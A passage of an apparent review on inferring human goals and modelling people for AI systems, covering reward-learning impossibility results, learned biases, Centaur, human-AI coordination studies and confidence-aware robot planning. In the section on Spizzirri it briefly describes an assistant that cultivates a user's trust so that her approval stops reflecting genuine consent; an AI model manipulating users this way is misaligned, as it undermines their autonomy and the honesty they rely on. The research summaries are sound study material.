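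They don't, because the sensible account also produces her behaviour. A program for the true pair becomes a program for π with one short extra instruction, "apply p to R". A program for π becomes a program for any of the three pairs with a few more. Therefore

K(contrived pair) ≤ K(true pair) + c,

where c is the length of the extra instructions. If "likes coffee and is a little short-sighted" is the shortest description of her behaviour, the contrived pairs can use that description too.

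The true pair of decision rule p and reward function R also has an opposite, (−p, −R), that produces the same behavior. Here −p is the rule that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R). Adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's goals from their opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the true pair is more complex than the contrived ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would lead away from the truth. A true account would have to include the strength of every bias in every situation, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also need judgments about which choices are mistakes, and cultures differ on those. If the conjecture is false, simplicity still produces a tie, and the mirror image doesn't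 depend on the conjecture.

The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could represent the true pair as a single character. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because a model of a person with no preferences takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

People's goals may still be knowable, but a machine needs some assumption besides simplicity to infer them. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a modest one will be enough. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions of this kind. The result doesn't affect a machine that only predicts behaviour, because every pair predicts the same behaviour. With limited data, a machine can reject an explanation that only lists the actions it has seen, because the list makes no prediction about a new street. It can't reject the mirror image this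 way, because the mirror image makes all the predictions that the true pair makes.

### Learning the rule with a neural network

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two modest assumptions. Both versions of their method assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough by itself, because a person with the opposite reward function who planned to minimize it would be just as consistent. One version therefore adds the assumption that the person is close to optimal, and the other adds that the machine knows her reward function in some of the tasks.

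They represent the person's rule with a differentiable planner, a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its layers imitate ten rounds of the Bellman update. The method can measure how a small change to the network or the reward function would change the policy. It can therefore adjust the network to match the person's policy when the rewards are known, or adjust the rewards when the network is assumed to be accurate.

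When the rewards are known in 7,000 tasks, the method learns the rule from those tasks and then infers the rewards in 1,000 others. When no rewards are known, it first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses it to make an initial guess at the rewards in 8,000 tasks. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together. The method uses the assumption that people are close to optimal only to set the starting point for this adjustment.

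Each task was a 14 × 14 grid with walls and seven reward squares, where moves sometimes slipped sideways. The simulated people were optimal, short-sighted, naive about temptation, sophisticated about temptation, or either overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each type had a version with Boltzmann noise and one without. The scores below are the true reward, as a percentage of the maximum, that a machine earns when it plans perfectly with the inferred rewards.

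| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learns the rule from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learns the rule from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal choice | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

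Learning the rule beat both fixed assumptions on average, largely because it didn't require knowing whether the person was noisy. A designer who knew whether the person was noisy could pick the better fixed assumption for each group and score 86.6% and 84.8%, about as well as the method with the near-optimal start. Known rewards helped more. The method that used them scored over 98% with the noisy naive and sophisticated people, while neither fixed assumption reached 78%.

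The gains were small partly because the network plans imperfectly. When the person was optimal and the network had learned from optimal behaviour, it scored 87.3%, compared with 98.1% for an exact planner. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their conclusion holds for people without noise, even biased ones. The exact planner scored 96.1% with the naive person, although it ignored her bias. But the exact planner scored only 8.7% with two of the noisy people, and across all twelve people it did worse than either learning method.

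The near-optimal start was essential. Without it, the score fell to 2.6%, even though the network predicted behaviour better. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal person's actions, up from 63.6% with the near-optimal start. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives reason to expect this kind of failure, in which the predictions are good but the reward function is nearly useless.

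Real people would be harder to learn from because they don't supply thousands of complete policies and, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, they probably have different biases in different tasks.

### What can break the tie

A second environment distinguishes between some explanations of the same behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player whose hand loses only if her opponent holds the two remaining tens. The odds against that are about 1,000 to 1, but he is betting very confidently. Instead of folding, she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may take his confidence as a sign that he has the stronger hand and want to flatter him by letting him win.

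Suppose she now plays another hand in which his cards are face up and weaker than hers, and that she follows her rule 95% of the time.

| Explanation | Calls when his cards are hidden | Calls when his weaker cards are face up |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win, trusts the odds | 95% | 95% |
| Wants him to win, trusts his confidence | 95% | 5% |
| Wants him to win, trusts the odds, does the opposite of what suits her | 95% | 95% |

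After the hidden hand, the first two explanations are equally likely. One call with his cards face up makes the first 19 times as likely as the second, and two calls make it 361 times as likely. The third explanation is the mirror image of the first, and no number of hands will let us tell them apart.

Knowing a person's reward function in one task can help reveal how she chooses her actions in another. If she certainly wanted to win one game, and used the same decision rule in both, playing it well would show that she doesn't choose moves that work against her own goals. Reddy and colleagues used known rewards in this way to infer what people believed about a spacecraft's physics. But the method depends on the assumed reward being correct, and a participant paid to win may also want to go home early.

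Asking the player what she wants only produces more behaviour to interpret, and a contrary player might give a contrary answer. Her answer can decide between explanations that fit her behaviour equally well if the designer assumes that she is honest and knows her own mind. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence against relying heavily on the second assumption: people report different values when an interviewer changes the order of the questions, and some change their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

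They also suggest looking inside the decision process. If the player were a computer program, researchers could check whether it calculated its chances from the cards or from its opponent's manner. To do this with a brain, researchers would need to know what its parts represent.

Each remedy relies on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a claim about which goals are plausible or what counts as a mistake. The weakest useful assumption may be that people usually do what suits their goals. That is enough to reject the contrary player, but it isn't enough to tell whether someone who keeps smoking values cigarettes or can't stop.

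### Bounding people's mistakes

A designer can assume a limit on how badly people choose without assuming why they choose badly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator k a limit εₖ. A reward function R remains possible if, for every demonstrator,

best achievable total under R − demonstrator k's total under R ≤ εₖ.

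If ε is 0.1 and the woman goes to the second café, the machine rules out every reward function under which the first is better by more than 0.1. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible reward functions, and the true one always stays in it if the limits are correct. If the limits are wrong, the machine can rule out the true reward function, as it would with the woman who had not noticed a new café that she would much prefer.

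A reward function that values everything equally can never be ruled out, because all behavior is optimal under it. The researchers therefore add another normative assumption by choosing, from the reward functions that remain, the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy that the designer knows to be bad.

The test used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, and each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The score is how far the truly best policy falls short of the best policy under the inferred reward function, so zero is ideal. The method's score fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A maximum entropy method hardly improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treats frequent behaviour as desirable and every demonstrator left most of the portals unused.

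They then trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using five artificial demonstrators who could each handle one of five operations. With the new method, the model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. With the maximum entropy method, it averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. In both tests the demonstrators' skills complemented one another, which favors the new method. If people shared a bias, watching more of them would not fill the gap it leaves.

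### People who are still learning

Another assumption is that people get better at choosing. Someone trying out film genres may choose badly at first and settle on thrillers later. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero over time.

The machine can find good options for such a person simply by assuming, at each step, that her previous choice was the best one. If each choice is worth between 0 and 1 and she loses at most f(T) over T choices, the machine loses at most 1 + f(T), because it repeats her losses one step later and loses at most 1 on its first guess. If f(T) is √T, for example, she loses at most 100 over 10,000 choices and the machine loses at most 101.

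No method is guaranteed to learn how much she values each option, because a person who settles on thrillers may never show how she ranks comedies and westerns. The paper proves that a machine can learn these values if she chooses Boltzmann-rationally and her estimates of them converge on the truth. The machine can then infer the values from how often she picks each option. It has to know β to do this, so the designer has again supplied most of the human model.

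### Learning one part of the model

A third approach fixes the form of the human model and learns one part of it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues did this for people who cross roads or overtake cars. They assumed that a person's reward function stays the same however far ahead she plans, and had the machine learn how her planning horizon changes with her situation.

A comparison model had the same planners but kept the mix of horizons fixed within each episode. It predicted 61.7% of actions on the road and 67.5% on the highway, 3.0 and 4.3 percentage points below the full model. Letting foresight vary within an episode therefore accounts for about a third of the full model's gain over the standard method on the road and about half on the highway.

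It is less clear that the learned horizons describe what people were thinking. On the road, people whose inferred foresight varied less reported more anxiety (correlation −0.30). The correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for each person's performance.

### When beliefs are unknown

Even a machine that knew someone's goals and knew that she chose optimally could still fail to predict her in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits of this kind for AI systems whose beliefs an observer can't see.

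In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its present patients. Treatment A works for all of the 40% who have a certain blood pressure, and treatment B works for half of them. Then every patient starts taking a second drug that gives them this blood pressure. The system's experience doesn't show how the other 60% would respond to either treatment after this change. It could believe that A would help anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and B anywhere from 20% to 80%. It could therefore believe that A's advantage is anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points, so an observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

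Bellot and colleagues show that the range narrows if the agent has experienced more environments. If the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Their method also assumes that the observer can measure what the agent is trying to achieve. If the observer knows nothing about how that measure relates to the agent's real goal, past behaviour again rules out nothing. These results are probably optimistic for people, because an observer usually has to infer a person's goals and beliefs together.

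### Whether there is a reward function to recover

All these methods assume that a reward function exists and that the difficulty is finding it. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that this assumption is itself a false claim about human values. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes it implies that one is better or that they are exactly equal. If Berlin is right, some conflicts between values can't be ranked this way, even with more data.

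A machine could keep several values separate and discard only options that are worse on all of them. But a system that moderates online content must eventually remove a post or leave it up, so it must weigh free expression against safety. Spizzirri adds that values can change meaning as technology changes. For example, a user may approve whatever an assistant proposes because it has cultivated her trust, and a measure of consent that counts approvals would not distinguish her approval from genuine consent.

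This philosophical argument depends on Berlin's view, which many philosophers dispute. The evidence on question order supports a weaker version. If what people say they value depends on how someone asks, a machine can fit a reward function to each way of asking, but the answers don't show which reward function to use.

One reply is that a reward function can be a useful summary even if nothing in the person's head corresponds to it. Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's approach: a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce, and this description helps people predict what bears will do as the climate changes. The road-crossing study gives the reply some support. Two methods with different assumptions about planning inferred similar rewards. Those rewards were higher for stepping forward than for standing still in all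 ten types of situation the researchers compared, although participants stood still more often in six of them. This is consistent with people wanting to cross and waiting only because of the cars.

The reply works better for predicting people than for helping them. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations of the woman's walk summarise it equally well, but they imply, respectively, that a machine should take her to the second café, keep her away from it or leave her alone. Choosing among them still requires a judgment about what is good for her. For coffee, that judgment is easy and a mistake does little harm, and Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor. The judgment is harder for designers of a content moderator, who must decide how much free expression is worth when it conflicts with safety.

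## Structured models against models learned from data alone

A machine that only has to predict people doesn't need to determine what is good for them, so it can use a black-box model and avoid false assumptions about goals, beliefs or choice rules. A designer may still prefer a structured model she knows is false, because its assumptions reduce the data the machine needs and let it make predictions about situations it has never observed.

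### Bias and variance

Statisticians describe this trade-off by splitting the error of a prediction into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Variance measures how much the prediction would change if the machine had collected a different sample.

Suppose a machine predicts how often a woman walks on to the second café on 20 kinds of morning, one for each combination of five weekdays and four types of weather. She does so 60% of the time on half of these kinds of morning and 80% of the time on the other half. A simple black-box model estimates each frequency separately. A structured model is built on the wrong assumption that weekday and weather make no difference, so it uses one average for all 20 kinds. After n mornings of each kind, the expected squared error is 0.20/n for the black-box model and 0.01 + 0.01/n for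 the structured model.

| Mornings of each kind | Black-box model | Structured model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.012 |
| 19 | 0.0105 | 0.0105 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.0101 |

The false assumption helps for the first 19 mornings of each kind, or 380 in total. If her frequencies were 69% and 71%, it would help for about 2,000 mornings of each kind.

Then it snows for the first time. The black-box model has no estimate for snow, while the structured model still predicts 70%. That guess is reasonable if snow affects her no more than rain does, but bad if snow keeps her at her desk. A neural network would also produce a number by extending patterns from other weather, but its design doesn't ensure that the number is sensible far from its data.

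### A robot car behind a driver

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, 2019) measured this trade-off in a simulated driving task. A robot car starts behind a human driver, and its goal is to get ahead. Its objective gives progress ten times as much weight as the driver's does. Its best strategy is to edge out of its lane so that the driver makes room.

The driver is simulated too. It plans five steps ahead, weighing distance from the other car, distance from the lane edges, progress, smooth control and staying on the road. It takes the first step, then plans again.

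The researchers compared three kinds of learner. The first uses a structured model, which they call a theory of mind. The five features and the way the driver plans are built in, and the learner uses IRL to learn only the weights from recordings of her driving near other cars. The model also assumes that she knows the robot's plan. The second uses a black-box model, a neural network that predicts her next moves from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. The third is model-free, so it makes no predictions about her and learns by trial and error which of its own actions earn reward.

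When the structured model's assumptions were all correct, it learned fastest and drove best. The black-box model drove almost as well but needed about 100 times as much data. The model-free learner needed several orders of magnitude more data than the black-box model and still drove worse.

The black-box model came close only if the robot alternated between driving with it and collecting new data. A version that learned from the same recordings as the structured model never learned to pass. Once a robot plans with a model, it gets into positions that the recordings don't contain, and the model's errors there take the robot even further from the recorded data. The total error over T steps of a model with error rate ε on its training data can grow in proportion to εT². The successful version therefore requires a robot to practise around people while it still drives badly.

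### Seven ways to be wrong about the driver

Choudhury and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in seven ways without changing the structured model's assumptions. They compared the structured model with the black-box model that kept collecting data.

| What the driver really does | What the structured model assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can't see cars in her blind spots | She sees all round | Structured model stays ahead |
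| Leaves a lane as soon as the robot angles towards it | She knows the robot's plan | Structured model stays ahead |
| Dislikes having a car in her blind spot | She has no such preference | Structured model stays ahead |
| Can turn and accelerate only half as hard | Her limits are normal | Both do worse, structured model stays ahead |
| Minds cars beside her more than cars behind her | Only distance matters | Black-box model overtakes after 900 samples |
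| Plans one step ahead | She plans five steps ahead | Black-box model overtakes after 500 samples |
| Drives slowly and stops dead if a car comes within two lengths behind | She plans for her goals | Black-box model is far better |

The first three rows are weaker evidence for false structure than they look, because the task hardly depended on the false assumptions. A robot that passes from behind is almost never in the driver's blind spot, and the two cars start in the same lane, so the rule about leaving a lane had no effect.

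The short-sighted driver shows the trade-off best. After about 250 samples, the car using the structured model had settled on changing lanes to get past her, while the car using the black-box model still drove into her. By about 1,000 samples, the black-box car had learned to stay partly in the lane and push her aside, which earned much more reward. The other car was still changing lanes after 2,500 samples, because no setting of the structured model's weights describes someone who plans only one step ahead.

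The researchers also trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the changed drivers without retraining. Both did worse when the change was large, but the structured model did better than the black-box model in every case, even for the driver who panics, for whom a retrained black-box model would have been far better.

In this last test, however, the structured model was correct while it was learning and became wrong only afterwards, so it had already learned the right weights when the situation changed. A model whose assumptions were wrong from the start would learn the wrong weights as well, as in the earlier example of a delayed reward. The evidence from real people is also less favourable to structured models. In Kim, Jeong and colleagues' study of road crossing and overtaking, a black-box model was the best at predicting actions on road layouts it had not seen.

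Choudhury and colleagues caution that they studied one task and that their changes may not resemble the ways real drivers differ from a model. The sample counts are therefore specific to this task. The broader pattern should hold more widely because it follows from the tradeoff between bias and variance. A structured model with false assumptions does better than a model learned from data alone when data is scarce, but worse once there is enough data. The more the task depends on the false assumptions, the less data it takes to reach that point.

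### Why it can be harmful to expect a good partner

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows that assuming people play well is much riskier in cooperation than in competition. A designer with little data may be tempted to make this assumption.

In a competitive game, a machine that expects its human opponent to play perfectly prepares for the worst, so her mistakes can only help it. In one example, it expects a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when she errs. In a cooperative game, the same expectation makes the machine rely on her to play well. In one such game, it goes left because it expects her to choose the branch worth 8 to each of them. She chooses the other branch, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

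Suppose going right would have guaranteed 4. If she finds the good branch with probability p, going left is worth 1 + 7p on average, so left is better only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. A machine that assumes p = 1 goes left no matter how poorly she plays.

Machines that practise only with one another can develop private conventions that even a skilled partner may not know. In the card game Hanabi, for example, some learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, a convention no human would immediately understand.

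Carroll and colleagues tested these ideas in a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks sharing a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, and serve the soup to earn 20 points. In one kitchen, the best plan is for the person to add onions while the machine serves. If the person instead goes for a plate and the machine assumes she will turn back, both end up doing the same job.

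The researchers trained some agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and others in a population of three agents. A third kind practised with a black-box model of people. To build this model, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network on half the data to imitate the players. A second network, trained on the other half, stood in for a new person.

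The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the stand-in. The agents that had practised with the imitation of people did much better with the stand-in. But a planner that relied on the imitation did much worse than one that knew exactly how the stand-in would act. All the players in that test chose their moves without randomness, and they often got stuck repeating them.

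### Sixty people in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model outscored both of the others in three kitchens and did about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage over each of them was statistically significant over all five kitchens combined.

These results exclude 41 games, many of them with people who weren't trying to cooperate and mostly got in the agent's way. With every game included, the advantage over the population-trained agent remained significant, but the advantage over the self-play agent narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

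The difference seems to have come from how well each agent adapted to people. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only one, and waited there for a person who was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and often adapted to the person's route.

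The gap was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people learn to work around an inflexible partner. The human model was very poor in two of the kitchens but still helped. This looks like the reverse of the driving result, since here a crude black-box model with only a few games' worth of data beat a structured assumption. The two results are consistent if we consider how false each assumption was. When Carroll and colleagues used the self-play agents to predict what people would do, the predictions were often confident and wrong.

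Another explanation is that the imitation was erratic and simply gave the agent practice with more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the population-trained agents had also met more varied partners and still did poorly. Later work gives the idea more support. *Overcooked* players can follow different conventions for dividing the work. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, and only the agent trained on a diverse set of conventions scored significantly higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner.

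Training an agent with partners who play well in different ways is not enough if people want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. An agent that had practised only with partners who maximise the score ignored the player's tomatoes and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes including partners with such preferences in training, even when the preferences lower the score.

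### A wrong theory as a starting point

Learning could not change the false assumptions in the structured driving model. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) used a false theory only as a starting point for learning, then corrected it with human data.

Their task was to predict what share of people choose one gamble over another. The theory, called BEAST, says that people choose gamble A if

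(A's expected value − B's) + (A's advantage from four other tendencies) + random error > 0.

BEAST assumes that people tend to expect the worst, treat all outcomes as equally likely, care whether a result is a gain or a loss, and avoid immediate regret. It predicts choices well for a psychological theory, but it is not exactly right.

Bourgin and colleagues invented about 100,000 pairs of gambles, calculated what BEAST predicts for each, and trained a neural network to reproduce those predictions. They then continued the training on real choices, in very small steps so that this did not immediately erase what the network had learned from BEAST.

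They first tried this on a 2015 prediction competition with 90 problems, 30 of them for testing. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted shares and its square root as a typical error in percentage points.

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, human choices only | 0.0739 | 27 points |
| BEAST alone | 0.0099 | 10 points |
| Competition winner, a modified BEAST | 0.0088 | 9 points |
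| Best earlier mix of BEAST and machine learning | 0.0070 | 8 points |
| Neural network, BEAST first and then human choices | 0.0053 | 7 points |

With so few problems, a network without a theory was useless. The theory alone did far better, and combining the two did better still. In a larger competition from 2018, the combined method had an error of 0.0048, compared with 0.0057 for the winner and 0.0070 for an updated BEAST.

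A model can easily score well by luck on thirty test problems, so Bourgin and colleagues collected choices from an average of 16 people on each of 13,006 new problems. They kept a fifth of the problems for testing and trained networks on different shares of the rest.

| Share of training data | Approximate number of problems | Reduction in squared error from starting with BEAST |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.023 |
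| 25% | 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With the smallest share of the data, starting from the theory reduced the network's error from 0.039 to 0.016, or from about 20 percentage points to 13. With all the data, both networks were off by about 10 points, so the theory made almost no difference. The best method other than a neural network had an error of 0.0141 when trained on all the data. The network that started from BEAST did slightly better with only 4% of the data, with an error of 0.0138.

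This is the clearest measured case of a wrong theory helping. Its benefit shrank as the data grew, as expected, but a model trained on human choices alone never overtook the one that started from BEAST, because enough human choices can correct BEAST's errors. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues used the assumption of near-optimal choice in the same way to learn a person's planning rule and rewards together.

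The study leaves open whether a theory still helps when conditions change. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and training on human choices could erase the parts of the theory that matter only in unusual situations. A designer who expects such situations might do better to keep some of the theory's structure fixed during training.

### Centaur and changed conditions

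Black-box models have had far more data to learn from since 2019. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, on 160 psychological experiments written out as text. The collection has more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and includes the 13,000 gambling problems from Bourgin and colleagues. The resulting model, Centaur, contains no explicit theory of how people choose.

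Binz and colleagues trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The scores are log losses per choice, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
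| Familiar kind of task, new number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to what people did, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur predicted better in all but one experiment.

The third row is evidence against the idea that structured models transfer better. The task was to choose repeatedly among three options. Guessing would score 1.10, so the cognitive model was only slightly better than guessing. The black-box model in the driving study was trained on a single task, whereas Centaur was trained on many. These included similar games with two options and with more than three, so the three-option game fell between cases in its training data. The second row also tests only a mild change, replacing spaceships with magic carpets while keeping the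 same underlying choices.

Logical reasoning is a bigger change, and the result is harder to interpret. The questions were based on the American law school admission test, which normally offers five answers. If the experiment also offered five, guessing would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. The further training clearly helped, but it may not have produced useful predictions. *Centaur* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes six other experiments unlike those in training, including moral decisions and economic games, and reports that the model captured human behaviour in all of them.

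### Predicting the next choice and simulating a person

In these tests, Centaur receives a record of everything a person has done so far and predicts only the next choice. To simulate a person, a model has to produce a series of choices, each based on its own earlier ones. Suppose a woman returns to the previous day's café nine times out of ten. A model that always predicts a return is right on 90% of days, but if it generates the series from its own predictions, it never changes café.

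Binz and colleagues tried such simulations in three tasks. In one, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the 52.8 that people earned. In another, some simulated players planned ahead and others repeated whatever had been rewarded, in a similar mix to real players. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which also tested three tasks, confirms that Centaur predicts well but finds that the behaviour Centaur generates by itself differs systematically from people's.

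A model can predict a person's next choice accurately and still be wrong about the several steps of behaviour that a machine must predict to plan around people. The black-box driving model that learned only from recordings failed for a similar reason. Accuracy on the next choice is therefore weak evidence that a robot could safely practise with a simulated person.

Other critics object that Centaur does not explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same approach would fit almost any data with statistical regularities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur reproduces the mix of planners and repeaters although it has no explicit mechanism for planning in that task. A designer who only wants predictions under familiar conditions can accept both points and still use Centaur. The objections matter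 more when conditions change, because knowing how people choose would help her judge which regularities will last.

Recent work tries to recover a theory from a black-box model. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro developed theories of choice from 50 experiments in which Centaur played the participants, 25 at a time. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people, and report that such theories can generalise to people. This reverses the method of Bourgin and colleagues, who used a theory to make up for scarce human data. Tests on real people remain essential because a theory built from Centaur's choices can reproduce its mistakes.

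## Acting when the person does not fit the model

When a machine works around people, someone will eventually do something that its model of people rated very unlikely, and the machine will have to act before its designers can correct the model. It can treat the unexpected action as evidence that its predictions are unreliable, and then either proceed more cautiously or let the person decide.

### Confidence as a running estimate

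Until now, β has described how reliably a person chooses. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses it to describe how much a robot should trust its model of the person. The paper calls β "model confidence", and the robot re-estimates it each time the person moves.

Suppose the robot considers two values, β = 5 with probability 0.9 and β = 0.1 with probability 0.1. The person then takes the worse of two actions whose values differ by 1. The chance of this is 1 / (1 + exp(5)), or 0.7%, if β is 5, and 1 / (1 + exp(0.1)), or 47.5%, if β is 0.1. By Bayes' rule,

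P(β = 0.1 | worse action) = 0.1 × 0.475 / (0.1 × 0.475 + 0.9 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.89.

Before this step, the robot estimated a 95% chance that she would take the better action next time. Now it estimates 58%. The robot regains confidence more slowly than it loses it, since she has to take the better action seven times in a row before β = 5 has a probability of 0.9 again. Fisac and colleagues also give old observations less weight over time, because a model can predict well at one moment and badly at the next.

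The robot turns these probabilities into a map of where the person might be at each future moment. Its planner rejects any path with more than a 1% chance of a collision at some moment. When β is low, her possible positions spread over more of the floor, so the planner rejects more paths and the robot stays farther from her.

### A quadcopter and 48 walks

Fisac and colleagues tested this with a simulated quadcopter drone crossing a room where a person was walking. The drone's model of the person assumes that she takes the shortest route to her goal. If the goal is 5 metres ahead, a one-metre step towards it has a value of −5, the negative of the total distance she will walk, and a one-metre step to the side has a value of about −6.1. With β = 10, the model makes the sidestep about 60,000 times less likely than the step ahead. With β = 0.05, it makes the two almost equally likely. The researchers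 compared a robot that kept updating its estimate of β with robots that held β fixed at each of these two values.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings and replayed them to the simulated quadcopter.

| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight walk to a goal the robot knows | Similar for all three robots | Similar for all three robots |
| Walk around a coffee spill the robot doesn't know about | Running estimate usually stays further away | Running estimate is fastest |
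| Walk to two known goals, then to an unknown one | Similar for all three robots | Running estimate is several seconds faster |

A method is rarely both safer and faster, but both fixed values of β have obvious faults. A robot with β = 0.05 makes large detours even around someone predictable, and one with β = 10 holds its course until it is dangerously close to someone unpredictable. A fixed β between these extremes might have narrowed the gap.

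The experiment measured distance as a stand-in for safety, and the people in the recordings could not react to the quadcopter. The 1% limit applies to each moment separately, so the total risk can be higher. Ten independent risks of 1%, for example, combine to 9.6%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic and rely on the robot's constant replanning to correct it.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues pursued the approach in a journal article, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*. More recently, *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds up the inference with hardware acceleration.

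The method also works with black-box predictors. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) describes a robot car approaching a junction at 21 metres per second with the right of way. Another car pulls out early, but the neural network predicts that it will stay behind the stop line because the cars around it do. With a running estimate of confidence, the robot car detects the danger 47.8 metres before the stop line, which leaves it about 2.3 seconds. Without one, it detects the danger at 5.83 metres, about 0.3 seconds away, and crashes despite braking as hard as it can.

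This is a single scene, but the same thing could easily happen whenever a driver starts a new manoeuvre. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) notes that a model may predict worse as a nearby vehicle begins to change lanes, so its method frequently updates its confidence in the model.

### Corrections the robot can't explain

A drone can keep away from a person it can't predict, but a robot that is learning a task from her has to decide how to interpret her behaviour. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues extend work they first presented in 2018 on robots whose candidate rewards lack a feature the person cares about.

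In one example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee to a table. Its reward function can include efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. A person guides the arm to keep the cup away from her body, but none of these features measures the cup's distance from her.

The robot keeps a joint belief about β and the reward weights θ. It fixes the length of θ, because doubling every weight and halving β would predict the same behaviour. When a demonstration fits some set of weights, the belief concentrates on those weights and a high β. When it fits none, the belief spreads over all the weights at low values of β. At β = 0, every set of weights predicts the same random behaviour, so the robot learns nothing about θ from the demonstration. The robot can then ask the person what she meant or carry on as before.

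Twelve people gave demonstrations. When they were protecting the laptop, the robot became highly confident in the right weights after 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were protecting their own bodies, it had low confidence in every set of weights, as intended.

Someone who pushes the arm while it is moving needs a faster response than this calculation allows. Bobu and colleagues therefore compare her push, u, with the smallest push, u\*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

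estimated β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight the model gives to her effort. Suppose she pushes the cup down towards the table with a force of 1.2 when 1 would have been enough. The difference in squares is 0.44. If she instead uses a force of 5 to turn the cup upright, and happens to lower it by the same amount, the difference is 24. The estimated β is then about 55 times lower.

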